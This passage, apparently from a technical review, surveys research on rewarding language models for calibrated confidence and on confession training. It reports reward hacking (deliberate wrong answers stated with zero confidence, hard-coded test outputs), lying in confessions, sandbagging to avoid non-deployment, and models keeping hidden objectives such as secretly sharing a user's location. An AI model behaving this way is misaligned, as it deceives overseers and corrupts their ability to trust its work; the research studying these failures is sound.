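| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 31 | 51 | 40 | 63 | 20 |
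| Brier-log hybrid | 32 | 33 | 29 | 61 | 19 |

With only a Brier or log score, the model got practically nothing right on any dataset. The doubled Brier term produced selective hacking on the modified HotpotQA, where the model answered 16% fewer easy questions correctly than with correctness-only training, 45% fewer medium ones and 54% fewer hard ones. Adding the full log score reduced correct answers further at every difficulty level, as expected from its higher threshold. By the end of training, a hacking model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues say the results for the other two models largely fit the theory.

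The results on the mathematics problems fit the theory less well. With the doubled Brier term, the model gave up entirely on DeepMath but lost almost no accuracy on BigMath, even on hard problems that it got right only a third of the time. Under the theory, it should have given up on those hard problems.

One possible explanation is that a model can give up selectively only if it can tell which questions are hard. On BigMath it was right on 95% of the easy problems and 75% of the medium ones, so a model that couldn't identify the hard ones would get more reward by attempting everything. On DeepMath even correctness-only training brought it to just 53% on the easy problems, and it presumably started lower, so giving up on everything would have brought more reward early on. After that it would have had few right answers to learn from. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs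 to future work.

Most of the safe rewards kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The exception was the *Brier-log hybrid*, the rule from the previous section that penalises overstatement more than understatement. Although it meets all the conditions, training with it gave 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems instead of 53%.

Weak incentives may explain this. If the model's chance of being right rises from 30% to 40%, its average reward rises by 0.043 under the hybrid, compared with 0.07 under RLCR and 0.10 under plain correctness. Giving up therefore lowers the model's reward only slightly under the hybrid.

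### From overconfident to underconfident

Tan and colleagues order their safe rewards by the kind of error they penalise less. Rewarding correctness alone is at the overconfident end, because it doesn't penalise misreports. RLCR is in the middle, because it penalises overstatement and understatement equally, and the hybrid is at the underconfident end. Two families of rules, each with an adjustable number k, fall between these three.

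The rules differ in h, whose size at each confidence is the curvature of G described earlier. For RLCR, h is constant. In the overconfident family it is proportional to 1/(1/k + c), so it is greatest near zero confidence. In the underconfident family it is proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − c), so it is greatest near full confidence. Both families approach RLCR as k shrinks towards zero. As k grows, the overconfident family approaches plain correctness and the underconfident family approaches the hybrid.

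At a belief of 0.7 and k = 1,000, the overconfident rule lowers the model's expected reward by 0.004 for claiming 0.9 and by 0.006 for claiming 0.5. RLCR lowers it by 0.04 in both cases. The overconfident rule favours overstatement, but its main problem is that it gives the model very little reason to avoid either overstating or understating its confidence.

The trained models mostly followed this order. Tan and colleagues subtracted average confidence from accuracy and found that overconfidence fell as they moved from the correctness-only reward towards the hybrid. On BigMath, the k = 1,000 rule left Qwen 2.5 only slightly less overconfident than the correctness-only reward did, while RLCR and the hybrid both calibrated it well. Qwen 3 on DeepMath was an exception, which they attribute to its many invalidly formatted outputs.

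They suggest that a biased rule could be useful when a model is too limited, or too hard to train, to be both accurate and calibrated. On DeepMath, though, the rules towards the underconfident end produced the lowest accuracy.

### Penalties with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues take another route, in which the model states no probability at all. The question comes with a confidence threshold t, and the model either answers or says "I don't know". A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, which leaves the ordinary accuracy score. An answer with probability p of being right earns on average

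p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected reward for answering is positive if p, the model's chance of being right, is above the threshold t and negative if it is below, so the model does best by answering only when p exceeds t. The model never gains from a deliberate error, because it can abstain openly without penalty.

The weakness is that each decision to answer or abstain reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. Damani and colleagues tested a similar reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentives as a threshold of 50%. When they then asked the trained model to state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31.

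In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. They drew a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each question and stated it in the prompt, along with the penalty. The model's refusal rate hardly responded to the threshold, though varying it during training ought to teach the model more. The model refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carried no penalty, and the ratio of right answers to wrong ones didn't improve as the threshold rose.

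Wu and colleagues blame the noise that the random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties probably contributed. A wrong answer at a threshold of 99% loses 99 points, and if all thresholds are equally likely, the average penalty for a wrong answer is infinite.

### Averaging over thresholds

Their solution was to have the model state a confidence q once, and then to work out what it would have earned at every threshold. If q is at least t, the answer counts as given, and otherwise the model counts as having abstained. The reward is the average over all thresholds. The designer chooses how much weight w(t) each threshold gets, and with Kalai and colleagues' scores, the expected reward is

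∫₀^q w(t) · (p − t)/(1 − t) dt.

The integral runs only up to q because the model abstains, and earns 0, at every threshold above its stated confidence. As q rises towards p, the integral adds thresholds below p, where answering earns a positive reward on average. Once q passes p, it adds thresholds where the average reward for answering is negative. The expected total is therefore highest at q = p, so the reward is a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if every threshold has some weight.

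By the same formula, a model can't gain from a deliberate error. A higher chance of being right increases the expected reward at every threshold at which the model answers. A deliberate error reported with 0% confidence earns zero, and an honest reporter earns at least that on average.

Some familiar rewards come out of this. With equal weight on all thresholds, a right answer earns q and a wrong one q + ln(1 − q), which is the Brier-log hybrid. With weight 2(1 − t), which puts less emphasis on high thresholds, a right answer earns

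∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong one earns −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q². This is the RLCR reward.

Wu and colleagues also get the RLCR reward, but with equal weights on the thresholds, because they had already rescaled the scores at each one. After rescaling, a right answer always earns 1, a wrong answer always earns −1, and an abstention earns 2t − 1. The rescaling doesn't change the best decision at any threshold, and it removes the unlimited penalty. It also multiplies the differences between the scores by 2(1 − t), which has the same effect as the weighting above.

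They also tried giving most of the weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, because they thought a model should be able to act both as a test-taker who always guesses and as an adviser who speaks only when nearly certain. After they cut off the extremes, this gave a rescaled version of the clipped log score. It is another way to make the log score safe, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest allowed confidence.

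Tan and colleagues prove that every such average is a non-hackable reward, and that every smooth non-hackable reward is such an average plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. Rewarding only correctness is the case where the thresholds have no weight and the fixed amounts are 1 and 0. So a designer who accepts the conditions for a safe reward chooses only how much each threshold matters and how large a flat bonus to add for right answers. The designer doesn't need to know the user's threshold during training, because a user who wants only answers with confidence above 90% can hide the rest afterwards.

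## Training models with scoring-rule rewards and what it achieved

Training with the RLCR reward, which is correctness minus the Brier penalty, differs from ordinary reinforcement learning mainly in the prompt and the score. Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their prompt asks for four labelled fields in this order: the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The analysis should name specific doubts, such as an ambiguity in the question, but should not try to repair the answer. A separate format reward trains the model to follow this layout.

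The model writes 32 responses to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they differ. A program reads the answer and the confidence from each response, checks the answer against the key and computes the reward. With four responses instead of 32, the result might be:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.745 |
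| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.535 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.025 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.255 |

The *optimiser*, the procedure that uses rewards to update the model, then makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely, in proportion to the values in the last column. Damani and colleagues used a modified form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), named after this comparison within a group.

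Every word of a response gets the same number, so the update makes the fourth response's sensible confidence of 0.2 less likely along with the wrong answer before it. This adds noise to training, but the noise averages out over many groups because wrong answers with a confidence of 0.2 still score better than wrong answers with 0.9.

### Results on factual questions

After one pass through 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, the RLCR model got 62.1% of 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions right. The same model trained on correctness alone got 63.0%. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 for RLCR and 0.37 for correctness-only training.

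The model rewarded only for correctness had never been trained to state its confidence, so Damani and colleagues added a request for it after the model's answer. Nearly all the confidences it gave were between 0.9 and 1, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The RLCR model gave confidences across the whole range and had an AUROC of 0.69.

Most of this gain came from removing overconfidence. The average Brier penalty fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 62.1% confidence would get 0.235. Only the remaining 0.025 or so reflects an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average probability that the correctness-only model gave to the words of its answer already separated the two slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but these probabilities were far too high overall.

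RLCR's advantage is clearer on other kinds of question. On six datasets not used in training, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science, average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR. Accuracy was 56.2% for RLCR and 53.9% for correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 is still large. The model's confidences in rival answers to the same question also often added up to more than 1 on these datasets.

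The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to write the same analysis of its doubts, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, but its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Developers who pay by the token may find the savings worth the higher error.

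### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

Damani and colleagues trained models on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. On three mathematics test sets, the model trained with RLCR got 72.7% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, while the model trained only for correctness got 72.9% right with an ECE of 0.26.

The model's analyses in the mathematics runs were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, Damani and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a step-by-step check of each of 500 solutions by the original model, then trained that model to imitate the results before starting reinforcement learning. With this warm-up, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, and ECE fell to 0.08.

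The warm-up lowered accuracy outside mathematics. On five non-mathematical datasets, accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.5% for correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when they added a line to the prompt telling the model not to put numbers there if the question had nothing to do with mathematics. Most of the loss therefore came from a habit learned in mathematics training, and not from the forgetting they had first suspected.

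### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA run with two other models. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with RLCR on Big-Math as a baseline for their own method. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training in all of these runs. "Similar" means test questions of the kind used in training, and correctness-only training comes first in each pair of numbers.

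| Model and training data | Source | Accuracy, similar (%) | ECE, similar | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 63.0 / 62.1 | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 61.7 / 61.3 | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.48 / 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 62.7 / 61.8 | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | Damani and colleagues | 72.9 / 72.7 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.49 / 0.25 |
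| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | Lee and Lee | 56.9 / 54.8 | 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | Lee and Lee | 66.6 / 66.0 | 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.22 |
| Llama-8B (distilled), Big-Math | Lee and Lee | 59.5 / 52.1 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.28 |

Calibration improved in every run, but the ECE of 0.03 is the best case and not a typical one. Accuracy fell by less than a point in five runs, by 2 points in another and by more than 7 in the last. (Lee and Lee's test sets include hard competition problems, so their figures are not comparable with Damani and colleagues' own.)

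The theorem behind RLCR shows that accuracy and calibration don't conflict in the best possible output, but RLCR could still slow learning because it only weakly rewards improvement on questions a model mostly gets wrong. Lee and Lee's runs fit this explanation in part: the accuracy loss was largest for the model that started with the lowest accuracy (33%) and smallest for the one that started with the highest (56%). But OLMo-2 started at 16% on HotpotQA and lost almost nothing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

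Wu and colleagues' average over equally weighted thresholds is the RLCR reward in another form, so their results are a further test of it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% after correctness-only training, a difference too small to mean much on 100 problems. Its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.18 instead of 0.56, and its AUROC was 0.90 instead of 0.79.

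On AUROC the small model beat much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.71. But Wu and colleagues had trained their own model to report its confidence on mathematics problems, and had only prompted the larger models for theirs. GPT-5 also solved 68% of the problems, and its calibration error of 0.16 was slightly lower than the small model's. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the small model was right 6% of the time. Training cut its calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46, a large improvement that still left it far too confident.

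The choice between Brier and log scores mattered less than having a proper score. On BeyondAIME, Wu and colleagues' clipped log reward gave about the same calibration error as the Brier reward, 0.17, but a lower AUROC, 0.85. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' log-score run had an expected calibration error of 0.07.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model report two numbers: its confidence a in its answer and its confidence r in its reasoning. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty of λ₁(a − r)² for a right answer or λ₂r² for a wrong one, where the designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The penalty is meant to make the model report high confidence only if it judges both its answer and its reasoning to be sound.

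RL-ARC recovered much of the lost accuracy. The distilled Llama model reached 56.7% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 52.1% under RLCR. ECE on other datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for that model, from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3.

However, the added penalty makes the reward improper. To earn a high r when right, the model risks a penalty when wrong, so r stays below a, and the term (a − r)² then pulls a down. If both weights are 1, the best answer confidence for a true chance of p is

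a = p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the best report is 58%, with a reasoning confidence of about 40%. Smaller weights reduce the understatement without removing it. These models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a reward that favours understatement will tend to improve their ECE on those questions, even if they have learned nothing more about which answers are right. AUROC, which a uniform shift in confidence doesn't affect, supports this reading for two of the three models. On other datasets, it was the same under RL-ARC as under RLCR for Qwen2.5 (0.54) and Llama (0.64). For Qwen3 it rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so the second confidence may have added information for that model.

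### Training only the confidence

Other designs don't apply the confidence reward to the answer, so the model gains nothing by making its answer worse. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), the model answers first, and reinforcement learning trains only the confidence it states afterwards. The reward is a log score, which Tan and colleagues note is clipped.

Damani and colleagues used an adapted version of this method with the Brier score in the run where, after correctness training, they rewarded only the analysis and the confidence. ECE on HotpotQA was good, at 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right but very little about which answers were right. Damani and colleagues suggest that correctness training had left too little variety in the model's outputs, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other.

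*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains for accuracy and calibration at the same time but with separate rewards. It argues that the two goals push the updates in conflicting directions when they share one reward. Its method, DCPO, assigns one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the confidence tokens, and masks the updates so that each reward affects only its own tokens.

Suppose we apply such a separation to the four responses from the start of this section, rewarding the reasoning and answer with 1 or 0 for correctness and the confidence with the Brier penalty. In the fourth response, the confidence of 0.2 now scores 0.245 above the group's average confidence reward, whereas under RLCR it shared a score of −0.255 with the wrong answer. The update therefore reinforces the good confidence report while still making the wrong answer less likely.

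ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, averages the Brier score over every confidence value from 0 to 100, so it doesn't need to sample confidences, and each graded answer adjusts all 101 values at once. In RLCR, a graded answer provides evidence only about the confidences the model stated. After ConfTuner training on HotpotQA, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen.

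Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, recommend the same approach for small models that choose among listed options, such as which office should handle a court letter. They argue that when the right label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling. This works because the scoring rule can be computed from the probabilities the model outputs. No such formula exists for written reasoning, so a developer who wants to improve the analysis a model writes before stating its confidence still has to sample responses and reward them.

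### Several answers with probabilities

When two diagnoses are plausible, a doctor would want to see both, with a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty over the three.

On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can count as correct, this model found 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 from three separate attempts by a single-answer RLCR model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. Its first answer was right less often (43% against 55%), but its confidence in that answer was equally well calibrated (ECE of 0.01 against 0.02).

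On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the first answer's ECE was 0.31, much worse than single-answer RLCR's 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model kept making its three confidences add up to 1. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower. The reward would have favoured lower totals, but the model didn't try them often enough in training to learn this.

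### Comparison with a separate classifier

A developer could also leave the model as it is and train a second one to grade it. Damani and colleagues did this with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which read each question and the correctness-only model's solution and learned to predict whether the answer was right. They tried both a log loss and a Brier loss. With the log loss, the results were:

| Test questions | Classifier: AUROC | RLCR: AUROC | Classifier: ECE | RLCR: ECE |
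|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Other datasets, after HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other datasets, after mathematics | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The classifier was competitive with RLCR on familiar questions and separated right from wrong answers considerably better on mathematics, but RLCR was better on unfamiliar questions. Lee and Lee found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B: an external estimator's AUROC was 0.83 on mathematics, compared with 0.76 for RLCR, and 0.57 elsewhere, compared with 0.66 for RLCR. A probe that needs less compute, applying a linear formula to the model's final internal state, did worse than the full classifier in most of Damani and colleagues' comparisons.

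Some training methods produce a classifier as a by-product. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older alternative to GRPO, trains a second network called a *critic* to predict the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's squared error is the Brier penalty, so its prediction is a confidence. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the critic from plain correctness training had a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME, compared with 0.18 for the RLCR-style model's stated confidences. On SimpleQA, the critic had the larger calibration error, 0.67 compared with 0.46, but a slightly higher AUROC.

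The written analysis may be one reason stated confidences transfer better. When Damani and colleagues removed it, RLCR's ECE on other datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, about the same as the classifier's. They also suggest that training the confidence while the model itself improves makes it more robust. For a single, well-known kind of question, a classifier may be the better choice if the developer can run a second model.

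### How the optimiser can undo a proper reward

The proofs for proper rules concern the average reward, but standard GRPO changes the rewards before using them, subtracting the group's average and then dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division can make a model overconfident even if the reward is strictly proper.

They studied predictions of chance events, where every response in a group faces the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, half the group reports 0.7 and the other half reports 0.9, and the reward is minus the Brier penalty:

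| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | 0.9 relative to group average | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the report of 0.9 scores worse on average, as it should under a proper rule, because its gain when the event happens is only a quarter of its loss when the event doesn't happen. The standard deviation is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equal. The advantage then goes to whichever report scores better more often, and for a likely event that is always the higher one. By the same reasoning, 0.99 beats 0.9, so training pushes the reports towards certainty.

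In general, if μ₁ and σ₁ are the group's average reward and standard deviation when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it doesn't, the average push towards a report q is approximately

p · (S(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (S(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

If the standard deviations were equal, this would favour the same report as the original rule. Bereket and Leskovec calculate that the bias is small while the reports are widely spread. As the reports cluster above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which reduces the penalty for overconfidence. The reports then become more extreme and the imbalance grows.

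The first experiment used a log-score reward and 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of responses, drove the reported probabilities to the lowest or highest value allowed, 1% or 99%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239 with this division and 0.002 without it. In the second experiment, which used laboratory data, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

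Subtracting the average without dividing fixes the problem. PPO also avoids it, as does RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. Both had an ECE of 0.04 on the gene data. Accuracy was nearly the same under all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. Tracking the reward on held-out questions would have revealed it, because that reward began to fall early in the GRPO run.

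The same thing can happen when a model reports confidence in its own answers. If all the responses to a question give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, and the group is in the same position as a group predicting a chance event. Damani and colleagues removed the division from their version of GRPO, so their results don't show what RLCR would do under standard GRPO.

### Longer answers and larger models

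Apart from Bereket and Leskovec's artificial model, all the trained models with results in this section have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the test questions have a short answer that a program or another model can check. The larger models in Wu and colleagues' comparison were only prompted, so their results don't show what this training would do to them.

Results are already weaker in programming. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks checked by unit tests, Puri and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.56 after correctness-only training and 0.53 after single-answer RLCR. Training the model to give three answers reduced it to 0.37. That is still poor, so a proper reward and a reliable check were evidently not enough to produce good calibration in this case.

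A single confidence is also less useful for a long answer, because it doesn't tell the user where the mistake might be. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence to every sentence and scores that confidence by whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. Wu and colleagues tried to train without such judgements. Their model gave a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, and the training program combined these into one number and scored it against the final answer.

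How the program combines the step confidences changes what the model learns. If it multiplies them, ten steps at 80% give 11% for the whole solution. That may be a fair figure for a solution that is probably wrong, so training does little to correct the ten inflated confidences. If the program takes the lowest confidence instead, at least one step must be at 11% to give the same result, which pushes the model to single out its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product and 0.79 after training with the minimum.

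This kind of training would take more compute on tasks that last hours, because each attempt yields only one final outcome, and it takes dozens of outcomes to distinguish even a 10-point error in a reported probability from noise. Collecting that many outcomes takes little compute for trivia questions, but a lot if each one requires a day of a model's work.

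## Rewarding confessions separately from the task

A model's stated confidence indicates how likely its answer is to be right, but not whether the model ignored an instruction or wrote a program that passes the tests without doing what it was meant to do. A developer can ask the model about such faults and reward it for answering truthfully. Whether a truthful answer earns the most reward depends on how much reward the model loses by admitting a fault.

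Suppose a model has written a function that only returns the outputs the tests expect. The judge overlooked the trick, so the model has earned a task reward of 1. The developer now asks whether it cut any corners, and a second judge gives 1 point for any report it accepts as true. This judge accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. The average rewards are:

| Report | Admission cancels the task reward | Task reward stands |
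|---|---|---|
| "I hard-coded the outputs" | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| "The function works as asked" | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

A model that used a trick to earn its task reward does better by admitting the trick if it keeps that reward, but by lying if an admission would cancel it.

Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, d the chance that it accepts a false denial, and L the task reward that the model loses by admitting a fault. Admitting the fault gives a higher expected reward only if a − d is greater than L. With L = 1, no judge is good enough, because a − d can't exceed 1. With L = 0, a only has to be greater than d.

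A developer could also outweigh the loss by tripling the reward for the report. But if that reward applies to the model's whole output, the model can increase it by behaving in ways that are easy to report on. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true admissions of blatant cheating but only 70% of true claims to have followed every instruction, which are harder to check. The tripled reward is then 0.6 higher on average for cheating and admitting it than for honest work. A model that answers wrongly on purpose and states 0% confidence exploits the same weakness. The remedy in both cases is to apply the report's reward only to the text of the report.

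### OpenAI's method

The confession method that OpenAI published in December 2025 separates the rewards in this way. Training proceeds in five steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual judges score the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not from the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
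3. The model writes a report in three parts. It lists every explicit and implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether the answer satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for the completeness of the objectives, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of the uncertainties.
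5. The training program applies this score to the confession only. The reward for the answer stays as it was.

Without a score for completeness, a model could leave an instruction off the list and never have to say whether it had followed it. The model can use the list of uncertainties to report doubts that don't amount to admissions.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep what it gained by misbehaving. In one example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a hack, so hacking is the best strategy for the answer. If a false confession would also fool the confession judge half the time, honesty is still the best strategy for the confession as long as that judge accepts honest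 confessions more than half the time.

The method therefore gives the model no reason to hack less. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour during training and after release, not to prevent it. The developer also has to leave the task reward unchanged after a confession. If she cancels rewards for answers whose faults the model has admitted, the incentives return to those in the middle column of the table.

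The guarantee of honesty is weaker for confessions than for the Brier score, where a short proof shows that honest reporting is optimal for every belief. For confessions, the developer has to assume that the judge accepts true accounts more often than false ones, for each kind of fault the model might commit. OpenAI expects this because it thinks the truth is easier to tell and to check than a convincing lie, but this claim about judges needs testing.

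Confession training works even where nobody knows the right answer. The judge doesn't need labels showing whether the model really complied, so Barak and colleagues propose adding confession training to all of a developer's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. If the model were trained to confess only in staged tests of temptation, it might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble them.

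### Separate rewards, shared weights

The same network writes the answer and the confession, so training on either one changes weights (the model's internal numbers) that the other also uses. If the task reward often rewards bluffing, the model could start to bluff in its confessions too, even though bluffing there was never rewarded. The payoff table can't rule this out, because it compares only the rewards for two reports, not what else the model learns during training.

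Honesty training on shared weights could also, in theory, make a model worse at its tasks, as Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Split Personality Training*.

Sharing weights also has an advantage. Barak and colleagues explain that, unlike an outside monitor that only reads the text, a model writing its confession has access to the internal states it had while writing the answer, including any reasoning it never put into words. They had not measured how much this helps, and suggested comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers.

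### How many faults went unconfessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions, then tested it on tasks unlike those in training. It had designed these tests to provoke scheming, hacking, instruction violations and hallucinations. On average across the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its faults. If it misbehaved in one case out of ten, it failed to confess 44% of them. The tests were meant to provoke faults, so 8.8% is probably closer to the truth, but the 4.4% alone isn't enough to confirm this. The 4.4% also doesn't apply to ordinary use, where faults are rarer. It doesn't count false confessions either, so a model that confessed every time would score 0%.

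OpenAI reports that confessions were generally accurate, whether or not the model had committed a fault. It attributes nearly all the missed faults to real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Such a confession is false but honest, so a stronger incentive for honesty would do little to improve it.

These results are encouraging but limited. OpenAI used little computing power and data, and calls the work a proof of concept. The tests also gave models a reason to misbehave in their answers, but not to lie in their confessions. A model that hacks a test when the task is hard may have no particular reason to hide it afterwards, so we can't infer from a low rate of missed confessions how it would report if it had one.

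### Before and after training

To find out what the training itself had changed, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer and somewhat better training run. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour. They gave this definition to a separate judge model, which sorted the confessions into five categories:

| What the confession does | Correct if the behaviour occurred | Correct if it didn't |
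|---|---|---|
| Names an objective that failed because of the behaviour | Yes | No |
| Mentions the behaviour elsewhere, without marking an objective as failed | No | No |
| Discusses the behaviour but is unsure whether it occurred | No | No |
| Doesn't mention the behaviour | No | Yes |
| Claims that the behaviour didn't occur | No | Yes |

Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, because most confessions were already in one of the last two categories. When it had misbehaved, training moved many confessions into the first category. The main change was that the model marked an objective as failed where it would earlier have said it was unsure.

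A shift from doubt to admission makes confessions more useful to readers, but it isn't clearly a gain in honesty. A model that never meant to hide anything would shift in the same way if it began checking its work more thoroughly. The distinction matters because more careful checking wouldn't make a future model confess to something it wanted to hide.

On one test, the confessions got worse after training, with fewer falling into the first category. The test measured *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit.

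This confession is partial because it leaves out the motive, which is what a developer most needs to know. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right answer or failed on purpose, so a confession without the motive could be mistaken for an admission of ordinary incompetence.

### Fine-tuning on admitted mistakes

A developer can also teach admissions by example, without a judge or a reward. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, call their version *self-report fine-tuning*. They collected 385 school-level questions and wrote two short conversations for each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. The user then asks whether the previous response was true, and the assistant answers truthfully. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate both of the assistant's turns in all 770 conversations, so the model learned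 to give false answers half the time as well as to admit them.

They tested it on four much longer tasks, with 20 to 150 turns. In each task, the system prompt gave the model a hidden objective and told the model to keep it secret. For example, a model organising a day trip also had to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They summarised the results with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model admits every hidden objective and never invents one. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98.

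Further questions brought out 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. In another version, the prompt supplied a harmless cover story to use if the model accidentally revealed that it had a second objective. The cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks.

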